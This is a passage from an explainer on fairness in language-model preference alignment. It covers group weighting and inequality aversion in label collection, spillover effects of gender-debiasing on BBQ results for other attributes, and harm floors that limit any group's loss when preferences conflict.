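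Inequality aversion had much less effect. With equal weights, lowering ρ from 1 to −5 raised the average score of the lowest tenth by at most 0.3 points, because the personas' scores were already close together. In the African collection, the starting mean was 0.82 and the lowest tenth averaged 0.77. The formula adds 0.5 to each score, so at ρ = −5 a gain for someone at 0.77 counts only 25% more than the same gain for someone at 0.82.

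The same setting has a much stronger effect when scores vary more. In the survey answers Ding and colleagues also used from real Americans, the Midwest's starting mean was 0.43 and its lowest tenth averaged 0.24, so a gain at the lower score counts 3.9 times as much as one at the mean. Across four American regions, doubling the designated group's weight and setting ρ to −5 raised the group's score by 8 to 10 points and the lowest tenth's by 0.9 to 3.3 points, but lowered the mean by 0.4 to 0.5 points. Among the synthetic personas, the same combination lowered the average of the lowest tenth in three of the four collections. Developers therefore need to look at the spread of scores to tell how much protection a value of ρ gives.

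Designating the people with the lowest scores at the start doesn't guarantee a better result for whoever is worst served at the end. Ding and colleagues designated the 10% of personas with the lowest estimated starting scores, and that group gained 3.3 to 3.8 points. But other personas fell behind, so the lowest 10% at the end averaged 0.2 to 0.6 points less than the lowest 10% did under equal weights with no inequality aversion.

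Almost none of this showed up in the trained models. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues trained models under four combinations of settings, results for personas in the training data differed by at most 0.13 points, whether measured by the overall mean, the lowest tenth or the designated group. Using WAPA instead of picking comparisons at random made a larger difference, of at least 0.37 points. The settings probably mattered little because one model learns from all the labels, so one person's labels also improve its predictions for similar people. If so, a developer could collect more labels from a priority group with little loss to others, but couldn't assume that the trained model would reflect group weights set during collection.

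### Side effects on other groups

Training meant to help one group can harm people the developer wasn't thinking about. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three language models to avoid gender bias, then tested them on questions about other attributes, such as age, religion and disability. They used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. In one, parents are choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher, and the model has to say which is a bad teacher. Half the questions don't contain enough information, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The other half include the missing facts.

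After training on 3,847 gender questions, all three models were more accurate overall on every attribute. But on the questions without enough information, all three became less accurate about physical appearance, and Llama also became less accurate about sexual orientation and disability.

| Average change in accuracy (points) | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions without enough information | +2.8 | +3.7 | +2.9 |
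| Questions with enough information | +26.4 | +11.4 | +5.5 |

A model doesn't have to stereotype people by appearance to treat men and women fairly. These losses are therefore a failure of training, and a developer who tested for them might prevent them. The models improved most on questions where naming a person was correct, so the training may have made them too ready to name someone in other cases. Some of the gains also came from learning the answer format. After training, Mistral's share of valid answers rose by 8 percentage points on the gender questions that Paraschou and colleagues had held back for testing.

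The study measured agreement with the benchmark's correct answers, not how well the model fits people's preferences. For alignment scores, the lesson is mainly that a developer who improves a model for B should also check groups that were not part of the plan, and check them separately in each situation where the model behaves differently.

### Floors when preferences conflict

When people want different things from a shared output, a developer can still limit how much any one person loses. Wojtowicz and colleagues do this with a harm floor, maximising average welfare on the condition that nobody's welfare falls below a chosen level.

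Suppose a developer can use X for some responses and Y for the rest, and wants members of B to average at least 0.55. Using each model half the time meets this floor exactly. Members of A then average 0.84, and the population mean is 0.782, compared with 0.80 for X alone. The same mix would also be a best choice if each point for a member of B counted as 1.6 points, but X and Y would then tie, so any other mix would be equally good.

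Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this holds generally under their assumptions. A floor acts as extra weight on the person it protects if it is binding, meaning that somebody would otherwise fall below it, and adds no weight if it isn't. In the example, a floor of 0.40 or lower would change nothing, because X already meets it.

The extra weight also determines how much the mean falls as the floor rises. B has a fifth of the population and needs 60% more weight, which adds 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 to its share. Raising the floor by 0.01 therefore lowers the mean by 0.12 × 0.01 = 0.0012. In general, this rate of loss stays the same or increases as the floor rises. The floor can't exceed 0.70 here, because neither model gives B more than that.

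A floor can produce compromises that fixed weights alone would miss. X alone is the best choice if a point for B counts as 1.59 points, and Y alone is best at 1.61. A developer who adjusted the weight without setting a floor would switch from one model to the other.

The developer still has to choose the floor. Setting it at the level of a random choice between two responses means that nobody does worse than they would with a coin toss. Setting it as high as everyone's scores allow gives the maximin result. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a more flexible rule, in which people accept a personal loss if it brings a large enough public benefit. With a public-spirit setting γ between 0 and 1, the condition is

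(1 − γ) × personal loss ≤ γ × gain in the population mean.

Moving from Y to X lowers the score of each member of B by 0.30 and raises the mean by 0.036. The rule permits this only if γ is at least 0.89, so members of B would have to care very little about their own scores.

To see what floors might do in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues used choices by 2,387 annotators from the five-country dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected. They described each response with 15 features and estimated how much each annotator cared about each feature. They then calculated how well every annotator would fare under several rules, on a scale where choosing between responses at random scores zero.

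Some annotators scored below zero under each of the utilitarian rule, RLHF on pooled labels, and the strategyproof lottery over annotators. A floor at zero removes all such harm, while a lower floor permits a limited amount. Mean welfare falls as the floor rises toward zero, mainly because of a few people whose preferences are hard to reconcile with everyone else's. If one of these people left the dataset, their floor would no longer apply, and the others would benefit.

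These results rest on real choices, but the welfare scores are estimates, and Wojtowicz and colleagues did not train a language model with the floors. They estimated 15 preferences for each annotator from an average of 57 comparisons, and the estimates correctly predicted 74.5% of held-back choices. Some annotators whose preferences seem very unusual may simply have answered inconsistently. A strict floor would then make everyone else worse off to protect a preference that nobody holds. The researchers also split each annotator's choices into random halves and used each half to estimate how much people's participation affected others. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39.

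The same data suggest that people's preferences about language models' responses do conflict, since annotators often disagreed about which features made a response better or worse. In two other datasets, on allocating kidneys and distributing donated food, people mostly agreed on whether a feature counted for or against an option, but differed in how much it mattered to them. Compromise is easier in such cases, because a change that helps one person will often help the others too.

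### Finding out which problem a developer has

A developer can train a specialist for the badly served group and test it on that group alone to see how much the group's score could improve. If a specialist for B scores only 0.45, X's score of 0.40 may be close to the best available, or B may have too few labels for any model to learn from. If the specialist scores 0.70 or more, B's preferences are learnable. What A would lose then depends on whether the two groups need to share an output. If each person can get their own response, a personalised model could in principle give B the specialist's score without lowering A's. If they have to share, the developer should check how the specialist's outputs score with A.

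Failing to find a model that helps both groups doesn't prove that none exists. APPA had a higher average than a method designed to maximise the average, so a trade-off between two existing models may disappear with better training. A developer should be cautious about telling B that its low score is an unavoidable result of A's high one.

It is also too early to promise A that helping B won't make A worse off. PAFO's evidence for gains without losses comes from simulated users with fixed, consistent tastes, who are probably easier to learn about than real people. WAPA's trained models learned from synthetic personas, and APPA's scores came from predicted survey answers. The clearest evidence from real people's choices comes from the comparison of 2,387 annotators, in which protecting everyone from harm lowered the average.
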